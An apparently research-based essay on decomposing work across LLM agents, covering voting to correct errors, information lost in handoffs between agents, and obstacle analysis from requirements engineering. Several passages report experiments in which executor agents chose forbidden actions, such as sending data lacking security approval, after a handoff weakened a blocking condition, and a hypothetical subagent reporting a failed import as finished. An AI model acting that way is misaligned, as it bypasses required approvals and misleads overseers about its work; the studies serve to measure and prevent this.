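Many developers divide work finely because language models handle small tasks better than large ones. The usual argument starts from compounding error. If an agent has an independent 0.99 chance of getting each step right, and every step has to be right, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

Dividing the work further doesn't by itself raise the probability that every step succeeds. If each of the 100 steps becomes two, and each half is also 99% reliable, the probability falls from 0.37 to 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.13. Each half has to be about 99.5% reliable to get back to 0.37. Finer division therefore helps only if the smaller steps are sufficiently more reliable, or if it makes errors easier to correct.

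Smaller steps are often more reliable. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models an agent whose accuracy falls as its context grows, so a fresh agent can do better if the gain exceeds what is lost in the handoff. Aghzal and colleagues found that splitting a subgoal the agent couldn't carry out made it workable in 68% of cases with English plans and 73% with PDDL plans. However, splitting subgoals that were already compact could make them harder to carry out.

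Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used fine division to correct errors. Several agents attempt the same step independently, and the first answer to lead every other answer by k votes wins. If each agent is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are identical (the worst case), the winning answer is right with probability

v = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

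With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the fraction (1 − p)/p is about 0.0101 and its cube is about one in a million. An error rate of one in a hundred has become one in a million. Applied to whole tasks, the formula gives these probabilities of finishing without an error:

| Votes ahead (k) | 100 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.34 |
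| 4 | more than 0.9999 | 0.99 |

The larger number is the minimum number of moves to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Meyerson and colleagues gave each agent a single move. They used GPT-4.1 mini, which made roughly one error in a thousand steps, and set k to 3. The system made every move correctly.

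Voting needs small steps because agents are unlikely to give identical answers to long ones. If each move were 99% reliable, giving each agent 1,000 moves instead of one would cost more than 10,000 times as much, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formulas.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but they weren't entirely. More steps than expected had two wrong votes in the first two rounds, and one step took 18 rounds to settle. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since confused agents tended to give such answers.

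### A perfect vote on the wrong plan

Meyerson and colleagues assumed that someone had defined the steps in advance, and they put the strategy for solving the puzzle in every prompt. They did this to test execution separately from the ability to work out a strategy. So the decomposition was already known to be right, and voting only had to correct execution errors.

The strategy in the prompts works for any even number of disks, but not for an odd number. If someone gave the agents 21 disks and the same strategy, they could all follow it perfectly and agree on every vote, and the whole stack would still end up on the wrong peg after about two million legal moves.

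Let d be the probability that the decomposition is right, and assume that a wrong one always fails. The probability of achieving the goal in s steps is then d × vˢ. If d is 0.8 and the plan has 100 steps at 99% reliability, that probability is 0.29 without voting and 0.80 with k = 3. More votes can't raise it above 0.80. In the migration, customers couldn't log in if no subtask moved their login details, even if ten agents voted on every exported, converted and imported record.

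Agents could vote on the decomposition too. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results for this on multiplying large numbers. But arithmetic is a favourable case because the notation largely determines the steps. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly divided every expression of the form (a + b) × (c + d) into its three operations, but the brackets already show how to divide it.

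Planners that use the same model and receive the same request are likely to overlook the same things. If 40% of them include the login details and the rest produce the same incomplete plan, voting with k = 3 lowers the chance of a complete plan to 23%. *EvoMAS* (2026) describes a logic task in which five of six agents made the same mistake with brackets and gave the same wrong answer. The agent that combined the results got the right answer by running the expressions itself instead of counting votes.

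Finer division can also make a false domain property more damaging. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) varied how narrowly a system divided tax decisions among agents. Tool outages did little harm at any level of division, but a single invented record in a valid format lowered accuracy at every level. It did the most harm in the most finely divided systems and reversed the systems' ranking from the runs without faults. A narrow agent may see too little other information to notice that a record is wrong. Similarly, *OrchestraBench* found that content errors spread further in longer chains of agents, while tool failures didn't spread at all.

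The best size for a subtask depends on the task. *LAGO* (2026) trained a planner to produce smaller subtasks that were easier to verify. This improved overall results but caused some tasks that had previously succeeded to fail. *LAGO* concludes that a planner has to balance precision against coverage.

Correcting a wrong decomposition requires a check that can reject the plan itself. *QED* (2026), a system of agents that writes mathematical proofs, treats a bad proof, a bad plan and a fundamentally flawed approach as different failures. It may, for example, allow three attempts at a proof for each version of a plan, two revisions of each plan, and three entirely new decompositions. The agent that writes a new decomposition learns why the earlier ones failed, which an agent restored from a checkpoint would not. This works when a verifier can find the gap in a proof, but in the migration, nobody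 may notice that the plan left out login details until a customer can't log in.

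## What is lost when a subtask is handed to another agent?

A subagent usually gets only its brief, not the user's request or the reasons for the plan. If the brief for wiping the old customer database omits that someone must check the import first, the subagent has no earlier messages where it could find that rule.

Some products let an orchestrator avoid this. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a "fork", which inherits the orchestrator's whole conversation. For every subagent, it recommends a brief much like the one in the advice Willison quoted, plus success criteria and instructions on when to stop and report uncertainty. Neither recommended brief includes the user's own words or the reason for the subtask.

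Lutz found that interface faults in spacecraft software came mostly from poor communication between teams. In Wang and colleagues' study, ten of the failed runs began with a garbled task. Three studies from 2026 measure what agents lose in a handoff.

### A condition that stops nothing

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a condition that one agent has correctly found still constrains the next agent. In one task, a company wants to send a redacted summary to a vendor before a deadline. Sharing it outside the company requires a security review, and nobody has approved it yet. A reviewer agent, which sees the full policy, marks the missing approval as a blocker and suggests requesting it. A second agent, writing the handoff, calls the approval "a formality that will be completed after". An executor agent then acknowledges that the approval is missing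 but asks to send the summary anyway.

The executor had access to the fact throughout, but the second agent had turned it from a condition for sending into a remark about paperwork. In Letier and van Lamsweerde's terms, sending had a precondition that the handoff no longer contained. This is a specification error because Sun and colleagues had instructed the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and to stop for explicit blockers but not for caveats.

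Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had earlier described the same problem as "constraint drift" in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. In one of their examples, a rule against deleting anything outside the folder with the login code becomes "clean up irrelevant files" after a summary. They mainly argue for a new design, whereas Sun and colleagues measured the loss at a single handoff.

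The main experiment varied how the second agent wrote the handoff, across 1,296 episodes and six model configurations. In every episode the reviewer had correctly found the blocking condition, and the permissions never changed, so any condition that lost its force must have lost it in the handoff. The table shows most of the handoff variants.

| How the agent wrote the handoff | Condition lost its force | Executor chose a forbidden action |
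|---|---|---|
| Passed the condition on directly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shortened it over several simulated handoffs (multihop compression) | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to deal with (ownership deferral) | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Put an existing plan before the condition | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar case from the past | 38.3% | 24.2% |
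| Presented the team as agreed | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Shortened it but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0.0% |

A condition counts as having lost its force if the handoff no longer makes the action depend on it, so the second column includes handoffs that omit the condition. When the agent repeated that the risk was low, the prerequisite was missing or weakened in 37.5% of handoffs but had lost its force in 76.4%. In at least 38.9% of these handoffs, therefore, the prerequisite was still stated but the action no longer depended on it.

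Multihop compression damaged more handoffs than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. This may be because a compressed handoff often just omits information the executor needs, while ownership deferral can make an old note look like permission.

These percentages don't show how often ordinary handoffs fail, because the researchers chose variants that were likely to weaken the condition. The tasks were also synthetic, with invented companies, fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions. Across all variants, including the direct ones, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (without extended reasoning) weakened the condition in 70.4% of episodes and Qwen3.5-397B in 16.2%. GPT-5.4-mini weakened it in 22.7% of episodes but never chose a forbidden action.

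### A record with four fields

Sun and colleagues represent a blocking condition with four fields: whether to stop, what has to happen first, who can settle it, and what to do in the meantime. Records for the vendor summary and for the database migration could look like this:

| Field | Vendor summary | Migration |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Don't send the summary | Don't wipe the old database |
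| Unmet prerequisite | Approval from the security review | A check that every record has arrived |
| Responsible authority | The security reviewers | The manager |
| Fallback | Request approval | Ask for a short extension of the licence |

A test of the record ran 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, through two executors. Without repair, the executors recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four fields restored, they recognised it in 99.2% and never chose a forbidden action. Leaving out only the stop status lowered recognition to 40.6% and raised forbidden actions to 7.0% of runs. Leaving out any one of the other fields had little effect on recognition and none on forbidden actions.

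A second test added one field at a time to newly written handoffs.

| What the researchers restored | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite only | 73.4% |
| Responsible authority only | 21.9% |
| Fallback only | 10.9% |
| Stop status only | 0.0% |
| All four fields | 0.0% |

Telling the executor that approval was missing barely helped, but telling it to stop was enough. This is the clearest evidence for the difference between availability and force.

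The other three fields may still be needed. The missing approval never arrived in this experiment, so an executor that always refused to act would have had a perfect score. In real work approval often does arrive, and an agent that knows only that it must stop can't tell when it may continue or whom to ask. The researchers also filled in the fields from the correct original record. In a working system another agent has to fill them in, and it could write "formality" in the wrong field.

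### Good endings from damaged handoffs

Sun and colleagues also kept the 64 handoffs unchanged and changed only the executor's instructions. Telling the executor to check whether it could see a valid authorization reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. A stricter version of that instruction reduced them to zero, as did telling the executor to request human approval.

The instruction works because the executor no longer relies on the handoff to decide whether the condition matters. It looks for an authorization, doesn't find one and chooses a safe action. But 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged, and another agent that reads the same text without the instruction may be misled. In the migration, the agent assigned to wipe the old database might check for authorization and stop. The agent assigned to cancel the licence might read in the same summary that the import check is a formality,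 and cancel it.

Testers who look only at how a run ended would therefore miss the damage. A check on authorization also covers only one kind of condition, so it probably wouldn't help an agent whose brief left out the rule that customers must be able to edit their addresses during the export.

Still, a check just before a dangerous action takes little effort, and it works even when earlier agents have been careless. Li and colleagues propose a check that is independent of the model. Each safety rule would be a signed record outside the conversation, and a program would compare every critical action with the current rules before letting it run. If an agent tried to delete a failing test, the program would block the command, however the last summary described the task. But somebody first has to turn each rule into something a program can evaluate, which is much harder for "don't interrupt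 customers' access" than for "delete nothing outside this folder".

### One missing field name

A brief can also omit a plain technical detail. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), language models build small AI systems for a simulated business, such as one that reviews contracts for policy violations. An orchestrator interviews the business user and delegates the programming to a coding subagent, which sees only the instructions the orchestrator writes.

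In one build, Claude Opus 4.8, the orchestrator, had the name of the field in which documents would arrive, "file_data", but did not pass it on to its subagent. It wrote only that there would be optional files and that "the document text is whatever is in the input". The subagent wrote a program that looked for the text under "content", "data" and "b64", so the finished system never read the contracts it was supposed to review.

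Srivastava and colleagues audited 292 builds for interface failures like this one and sorted the causes.

| Cause | Failures | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff loss: the orchestrator knew the field name but never passed it on | 29 | Specification error in the brief |
| Elicitation gap: the orchestrator never learned the names from the user | 19 | Specification error in reading the request |
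| Implementation error: the subagent had the information and still got it wrong | 6 | Execution error |

Handoff loss affected 9.9% of all builds and 23.0% of builds whose systems had to read attachments. These figures are probably low because they exclude cases where the orchestrator passed on a name only after the subagent had written the code, which were counted as implementation errors.

By this split, 48 of the 54 failures were specification errors, a far larger share than in Wang and colleagues' runs. But the audit looked only for missing or wrong field names. A programmer can't guess a field name but can easily type it correctly once told. Orchestrators also failed to pass on business rules, users' answers and test conditions, but Srivastava and colleagues couldn't count those losses because a paraphrased rule is much harder to search for than a literal name.

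In contract review, builds with a handoff loss averaged 0.18, and builds without one averaged 0.44. Part of that gap comes from differences in model ability, because weaker models lost the name more often. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it in 18 attachment builds each. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in 4 of 18, and GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8.

When Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 worked in Claude Code or Codex, where the same agent could read the interface file and write the program, none of them failed to read attachments. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the coding subagent that file too. Copying a file is a better safeguard than asking the orchestrator to write more carefully, because their orchestrator was already instructed to include relevant context. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* describes a similar method. If one agent has searched a library for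 useful results, the orchestrator can attach that agent's memo unchanged, so the next agent doesn't have to search again.

### What orchestrators add and what they never hear

The coding subagent's brief contained too little, but in other cases the orchestrator adds false information to the brief. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave agents lists of facts to find on the web, such as the release years of five titles. They compared a single agent that could search with an orchestrator that had to send each item to a subagent, using the same model for both roles. In a third arrangement, the orchestrator could also answer from memory.

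One title was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, as orchestrator, asked its subagent for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The subagent correctly answered 2015, so the error was in the brief.

The user's request was partly at fault because it listed the titles without saying they were books. But the orchestrator could see five titles together, all of them books, while the subagent saw only one title and a confident description. GPT-5 also asked about a film when the title was another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent still guessed 1913.

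Additions like these were often useful when the model had been trained on information about the book. When GPT-5 added a medium, it was right 93% of the time for books from before its training data ended, but only 6% of the time for newer ones. Single agents also made false assumptions, but they still had the original request to look at when the search results seemed odd. Banning additions would also remove useful ones, such as the name of the author of *Sebring*, which helped a subagent find the right book.

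Information is also lost when a subagent reports back. When a website blocked access to a page, single agents still answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% when delegation was compulsory. The orchestrator received only the subagent's final answer, so if the subagent didn't mention that the World Bank's site had blocked it, the orchestrator could send the next subagent to the same site.

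Some orchestrators also rejected correct answers. GPT-OSS-120B rejected the correct publication year of a book, 2016, because it dated the book to 2022, and concluded "Subagent is wrong." This happened with at most 0.3% of correct answers. Orchestrators more often sent the same question out again after a correct answer. They did this with 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% about newer ones, which wastes money but seldom causes an error by itself.

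| Average accuracy | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Compulsory delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Across 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, compulsory delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 and better in 10. Optional delegation did worse in 22 and better in 7. Delegation usually did worse even though it allowed more searches in total. In the worst case, GPT-5's accuracy on economic growth figures for 2025 fell from 0.89 to 0.35 under compulsory delegation. Qwen3-30B, the smallest of the four models, did better with compulsory delegation in six of its eight tests.

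Prompting subagents to report the pages they couldn't open raised GPT-5's accuracy on the growth figures from 0.35 to 0.44, still far below the single agent's. The same instruction lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.64.

### When is a handoff worth the loss?

Stojanovska and colleagues used short tasks, such as finding five release years, so they barely tested delegation's main advantage, which is keeping a long task from overloading one agent's context. According to Anthropic, a separate context is most useful when a subtask produces more than 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task, and when it is clear which information to extract. For example, a subagent might read a customer's entire order history and return 50 to 100 tokens.

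*AOrchestra* shows how large the gain on harder tasks can be. With Gemini 3 Flash, its orchestrator and subagents solved 80.0% of questions on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks, while the next-best system using the same model solved 66.1%. On command-line tasks, the figures were 52.9% and 34.3%. But the system cost $0.79 per GAIA question, while a simple single agent cost $0.07 and solved 49.1%. So some of the improvement may come from doing more work rather than from dividing it.

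Giving a subagent the orchestrator's full context avoids the information loss of a brief, but it may work less well than giving it only the relevant parts. *AOrchestra* compared these approaches on 50 GAIA questions. Subagents solved 96% when the orchestrator selected the relevant context, 84% when they inherited all of it, and 86% when they received only an instruction. The last two results differ by one question. The sample is small, but the result fits the experience that irrelevant material distracts agents. Selecting context still requires the orchestrator to make a difficult judgement about what the subagent will need, and Opus 4.8 got this wrong when it left out a field name.

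A reasonable compromise is to select which background to pass on, but to copy exactly the user's request, interface definitions and any condition that must stop an action. These are usually short, and a small change in their wording can do a lot of damage. None of the three studies tested this combination.

Handoffs are least risky when the subtask has an exact statement and a reliable check. In a formal proof, an orchestrator can hand over a lemma word for word, and a proof checker will reject an argument that doesn't establish it. Martin describes how the 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shared a database, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) puts the time needed to formalize the proof at 30 hours. In the migration, importing every record from a given file comes fairly close to being this easy to specify and check. Deciding when to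 wipe the old database is harder to state exactly and check because it depends on the licence, the unfinished checks and what the manager has promised customers, so the orchestrator should make that decision itself.

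## How can one find in advance what would make a subgoal fail?

A subtask can fail even when an orchestrator chooses the right subgoal and writes a careful brief, because nobody thought about what might get in the way. Obstacle analysis is a method for finding such obstacles before the work starts. In the 2000 paper that sets it out, van Lamsweerde and Letier observe that first-draft goals tend to be too ideal. For example, a scientific journal might plan on every review coming back within four weeks. Software designed only for that case fails if a reviewer has the wrong deadline in mind, the request gets lost, or the author's file doesn't open.

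### What counts as an obstacle

Let G be a goal, Dom the known domain properties and O a condition that might get in the way. The symbol ¬ means "not". O is an obstacle to G if it meets two conditions:

1. Obstruction: {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G. If O occurs, the facts of the domain guarantee that G fails.
2. Possibility: {O, Dom} ⊭ false. The facts of the domain allow O to occur.

The second condition lets engineers ignore impossible cases. Suppose a device must raise an alarm whenever it is running and its pressure is too low. An engineer might worry that the alarm stays silent during start-up, and that the device could be starting up and running at low pressure at the same time. That would violate the goal, but the engineer can rule it out if the device can't be starting up and running at once.

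A set of obstacles O1, …, On is complete if

{¬O1, …, ¬On, Dom} ⊨ G

If none of these obstacles occurs, the goal must hold. This resembles the completeness condition for a decomposition, except that the absence of each obstacle replaces a subgoal.

A complete set of obstacles is easy to write but not necessarily useful. The single obstacle "G fails" is a complete set for any goal G, but it gives no guidance on what to do. The hard part is dividing it into conditions specific enough for someone to judge how likely each one is and to respond to it.

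### The runway, step by step

In the earlier aircraft example, reverse thrust depended on the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the plane moves on the runway. The assumption fails if the plane ever moves on the runway without its wheels turning. To find out how that could happen, van Lamsweerde and Letier list what must be true for the wheels to turn, then suppose that each condition is false.

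| Domain property | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| D1: Wheels turn only if they are out | O1: The plane is moving on the runway and its wheels are not out |
| D2: Wheels turn only if they are not blocked | O2: The plane is moving on the runway and its wheels are blocked |
| D3: Wheels turn only if the plane is not aquaplaning | O3: The plane is moving on the runway and aquaplaning |

To check whether the set is complete, suppose that none of the three obstacles ever occurs. Whenever the plane moves on the runway, its wheels are then out and unblocked, and it is not aquaplaning. It is tempting to conclude that the wheels must be turning, but D1 to D3 don't support that. They state what turning wheels need, and nothing in them rules out a fourth need. The conclusion requires one more property:

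D4: If the plane is moving on the runway, its wheels are out and unblocked, and it is not aquaplaning, then its wheels are turning.

The three obstacles are complete if Dom includes D4. Otherwise, one possibility remains: the plane is moving with its wheels out and unblocked, it isn't aquaplaning, and the wheels still don't turn. The engineer must then look for another cause or find a reason to believe D4.

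D4 is a claim about aircraft, and logic can't establish it. Wheels may also stay still when a plane touches down too lightly for the tyres to grip. If so, D4 is false, and an engineer who believed it would stop looking for other causes too early.

### Generating obstacles

Working backwards from the negated goal, as in the runway example, also applies to a meeting that every informed participant should attend. A person attends only if the meeting takes place, the date still suits them when it comes, and they have the right date in mind. Negating these conditions gives three obstacles: the organiser postpones the meeting indefinitely, something comes up at the last minute, or the participant believes the wrong date. Each obstacle can then be traced to its own causes. For example, the participant may believe the wrong date because the organiser sent it or because the participant confused two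 meetings.

The engineer can begin without a full list of domain properties by asking people who know the domain what must be true for the goal to succeed, and adding each answer to Dom. An agent could ask its user the same question.

Some obstacles recur so often that van Lamsweerde and Letier turned them into patterns, which they proved correct once with a theorem prover. One pattern, starvation, applies to any shared resource. For example, a library reader waits for a book, but every time a copy comes back, another reader borrows it first. Another pattern is used to find conditions that must persist. For an ambulance to reach an incident within 11 minutes, it must stay assigned to that incident and keep getting closer. So the goal fails if someone changes the ambulance's destination or cancels its order, or if the ambulance stops or drives the wrong way.

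Rules of thumb are faster than either technique but don't guarantee a correct or complete result. The rules depend on the type of goal. If an agent needs information, for example, the information may be unavailable, late or wrong. It may be wrong because the source was mistaken, because it changed on the way or went out of date, or because the agent drew a bad inference or confused one object, value or unit with another. This list dates from a time when the agents were people, devices and ordinary programs, but it also covers failures of language models. The agent that took a hotel's nightly price for the total confused two values, and GPT-5 confused two objects when it asked about a song instead of a novel.

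A later technique, which van Lamsweerde describes in an overview of the field, automates part of the search. A program looks for one course of events in which the goal fails and one in which it succeeds, and a learning algorithm generates a possible obstacle, a condition that separates the two. If the goal is to alert an ambulance crew by phone, the first failure the program finds is a crew that ignores the call, so the proposed obstacle is an unresponsive crew. A person selects among the proposed obstacles and can add domain properties, and the search repeats until the set of obstacles is complete.

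Searching for obstacles works best on subgoals that one agent can take responsibility for. "The migration fails" is an obstacle to the top-level goal, but it has to be broken down a lot before anyone can estimate its likelihood, and goals are easier to break down than obstacles. Van Lamsweerde and Letier want the search to be exhaustive when the goal concerns safety or security, and otherwise leave the stopping point to a comparison of costs and benefits.

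### Resolving them

Finding an obstacle early leaves more ways to deal with it, including some that are no longer open once the work has started.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Choose a different subgoal | Ask participants for their free dates instead of relying on electronic diaries that they don't keep up to date |
| Assign the subgoal to another agent | A busy participant's secretary supplies the dates |
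| Prevent the obstacle | An automatic brake keeps trains below the speed limit |
| Weaken the goal | An ambulance must reach the scene unless it breaks down |
| Change the domain | A video meeting removes the need for a convenient place |
| Make the obstacle rarer | A library fines readers who return books late |
| Restore the goal afterwards | The dispatcher sends a second ambulance if the first gets lost |
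| Limit the consequences | If a mine floods, an alarm gets the miners out |
| Do nothing | The obstacle is too unlikely or too harmless to matter |

Weakening a goal is easy to abuse. If the ambulance no longer has to arrive when it breaks down, something else must ensure that the patient still gets one. The change therefore has to spread through the goal tree, usually by making a neighbouring subgoal stricter. A resolution can also obstruct or contradict other goals, so the analysis must be repeated. Van Lamsweerde and Letier advise against settling on a resolution early, since an obstacle that looks minor may later turn out to threaten several goals.

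### The London Ambulance Service

London's new computer-aided dispatch system failed in October 1992 and again in November. To test their techniques, van Lamsweerde and Letier reconstructed the system's goals from the public inquiry's report, derived obstacles to each of the lowest-level subgoals, and compared these obstacles with what had gone wrong.

| Subgoal | Obstacle they derived | What happened in 1992 |
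|---|---|---|
| The software sends the order to the ambulance station | It doesn't send the order | No telephone line was free |
| The network carries the order | The order doesn't get through | Radio congestion and blackspots |
| The allocated ambulance sets off | Another ambulance takes the order | Crews took different vehicles from the ones allocated |
| The crew confirms that it has set off | The crew forgets, or presses the wrong button | Crews didn't press the status buttons, or pressed them in the wrong order |
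| The software records the confirmation | It ignores the message | The system failed to catch all the data |

According to the paper, the obstacles covered the various problems that occurred in both failures, and many that did not occur, such as a printer producing an unreadable order. For the two goals it sets out in detail, the paper lists about 35 obstacles, eight of which match something that happened.

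This evidence is weaker than it looks because the inquiry report was the source of both the goals and the failures, so the analysts knew the answers when they drew up the list. We can't tell whether engineers would have produced the same obstacles in 1991. Somewhat better evidence comes from a standard meeting-scheduler problem, for which the formal techniques generated all 17 obstacles that another researcher, Colin Potts, had found informally, and about a dozen more. But that compares the method with another analyst's list, not with later failures.

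The case also shows that people can know about an obstacle and still fail to guard against it. A crew in an unfamiliar part of the city may get lost, and the original dispatch system reduced that risk by sending ambulances only to incidents in their own division. The system that failed had abandoned this policy, and its replacement restored it. In 1992 several obstacles also occurred together and made one another worse. Someone who assesses each obstacle separately will underestimate their combined effect.

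### One subtask of the migration

Suppose the migration plan contains the subgoal "every exported record is imported before the switch". No single agent can take responsibility for it, because the import subagent controls the import and the orchestrator decides when to switch. The first step is therefore to divide the subgoal. The import subagent must import every exported record into the new database, and the orchestrator must not switch until every record is there.

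| Responsible agent | Obstacle | How to find it | Possible resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import subagent | The new database rejects a customer whose email address is already in use | Work back: a record gets in only if the database accepts it | Change the database so that two customers can share an address |
| Import subagent | A later record overwrites an earlier one with the same customer number | Persistence pattern: a record must stay in the database until the switch | Forbid overwriting |
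| Import subagent | The script stops before the end of the file | Work back: the script must reach every record | Resume from the last record imported |
| Orchestrator | It mistakes the report on a trial import for the report on the full one | Rule of thumb: confused information | Let a program compare the customer numbers in the file and the database |
| Either | A record is missing for some other reason | Completeness check: what remains if none of the above occurs? | Keep the export file so that staff can restore the record |

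One of these resolutions creates a new obstacle. A script that resumes after an interruption may import the last record twice, so the analysis has to cover the resumed import too.

Unlike a to-do list with the single entry "import", the table gives the orchestrator several things to put in the brief and one condition that must stop the switch. But it omits customers' login details, which no subtask moves. Asking what would make this subgoal fail doesn't reveal that the plan needs another subgoal. To find that out, the orchestrator has to ask what else could make the whole migration fail.

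### How likely is failure?

A list of forty obstacles doesn't help much if there is time to deal with only five. Cailliau's thesis *Software Requirements Engineering* (2018), which van Lamsweerde supervised, adds probabilities to the method, so that a goal has to hold in at least a given percentage of cases rather than always. London's ambulance standard already had this form, requiring an ambulance at the scene within 14 minutes in at least 95% of cases.

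Van Lamsweerde works through an example with assumed figures. A crew is outside the area it knows in 20% of cases, and its satellite navigation fails in 10%. When both happen, the crew gets lost 95% of the time. The probability of a lost ambulance is therefore

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.019

A lost ambulance is late 99% of the time. Traffic jams hold up 2% of ambulances and make 98% of those late, and 0.5% break down, all of which are late. An ambulance arrives on time if none of these things delays it, so the probability that it is late is

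1 − (1 − 0.019 × 0.99) × (1 − 0.02 × 0.98) × (1 − 0.005) ≈ 0.043

That leaves 95.7% on time, which seems to meet the standard. But the dispatcher must first allocate an ambulance, which succeeds in 98% of cases, and the ambulance must set off, which succeeds in about 99%. The probability of achieving the whole goal is

0.98 × 0.99 × 0.957 ≈ 0.928

This is 2.2 percentage points too low, even though each subgoal succeeds more than 95% of the time. With the other subgoals at these rates, no single cause of delay would take the service below 95%, but any two of the three would. Getting lost and getting stuck in traffic are the worst pair, which suggests dealing with them first.

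Multiplying in this way assumes that the obstacles are independent, but a lost crew may be more likely to drive into a traffic jam. In that case, the engineer can replace the two obstacles with three separate cases (only the first occurs, only the second occurs, or both occur) and estimate each one.

The estimates may also be wrong. Cailliau separates uncertainty about the world, such as whether a sensor will break, from uncertainty about the estimate, such as how often sensors of that kind break. A better design reduces the first kind, and more data or more experts reduce the second. The thesis also covers systems that monitor obstacles while running, update the estimates and change their countermeasures accordingly.

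### Does the method assume consistent agents?

*4D-ARE* objects that goal-oriented methods assume consistent agents and treat obstacles as exceptions, but it doesn't test these objections. In its motivating case, a bank's agent was asked why a region had completed only 80% of its target, and it replied with accurate figures instead of causes. According to the paper, the agent executed flawlessly, and the fault was that nobody had specified what it should reason about. The case therefore doesn't involve inconsistency.

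An engineer who adds probabilities to obstacle analysis can treat an agent's inconsistency as one more obstacle with a rate. Suppose the import script stops early in 10% of runs, and the subagent reports a stopped import as finished in 30% of those. If the orchestrator relies on the report, it switches over with records missing in 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of runs. A company that accepts this in at most 1% of runs needs a countermeasure. If a program compares the customer numbers before the switch and catches 95% of these cases, the rate falls to 0.15%.

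The objection about exceptions is stronger, since a language model does need prohibitions. Obstacle analysis can supply them, such as "never overwrite a record". But a prohibition in a prompt only makes the obstacle less likely, so the obstacle should stay on the list with a lower probability. To prevent overwriting, someone has to remove the subagent's permission to do it.

Probabilities are also harder to keep up to date for language models than for ambulances. Last year's breakdown rate for an ambulance is probably still about right, but a subagent's error rate may change with the next model or a rewording of the brief. However, a developer can run the same import fifty times in a test environment, while an ambulance service can't rerun emergencies. Subagents that use the same model may well fail on the same records, so assuming that their failures are independent also needs more care.

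### Can language models find the obstacles?

An agent that plans in a few minutes would have to do most of this analysis itself. The closest tests come from safety engineering, since a hazard is an obstacle to a safety goal.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that language models were effective at working through a checklist of ways an action can go wrong: it may be absent, incorrect, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or too short. This claim is based on its authors' experience with one running example, and the paper gives no error rates.

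*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on cases from a set of 3,000 that certified engineers had analysed for the car industry. In every case a car's motor produces unintended drive force, and the driving situation varies. The models had to describe the resulting hazard, then rate exposure, severity and how well the driver could control the situation. A fixed table turns these ratings into a safety level.

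Most models were nearly perfect at identifying who was at risk. They did much worse at describing how the malfunction leads to an accident in the given situation, where the best score was 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1. This seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that the models generally did well at generating hazardous events. Descriptions typically left out a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In one example, the engineers described a car going downhill, and the model placed it on a straight road. But the scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope, so the model may not have been given that detail.

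The models also underestimated risks, finding no safety level necessary in 14.9% of the cases where the engineers had assigned one. This share rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first. A few simple rules, such as treating every accident with a pedestrian as severe, gave better safety levels than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

There is less evidence on false alarms. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a model assigned the highest safety level to a case that the engineers had placed two levels lower. It gave too little weight to the fact that the car was already slowing and the pedestrian was 33 metres away. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) scores generated hazards by their similarity to reported incidents, but explains that false alarms are hard to count this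 way because a hazard that resembles none of those incidents may still be plausible. Most of the London obstacles would have counted as false alarms if they had been scored by similarity to reported incidents.

Wu and colleagues told the models what had malfunctioned, so their test doesn't measure how many hazards a model overlooks when it has to search for them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its tool has a language model list a system's controllers and their actions, then creates an empty slot for each of four ways in which each action could be unsafe. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip the possibility that an action is late or missing. However, if the model leaves out a controller, the tool creates no slots for that controller's actions.

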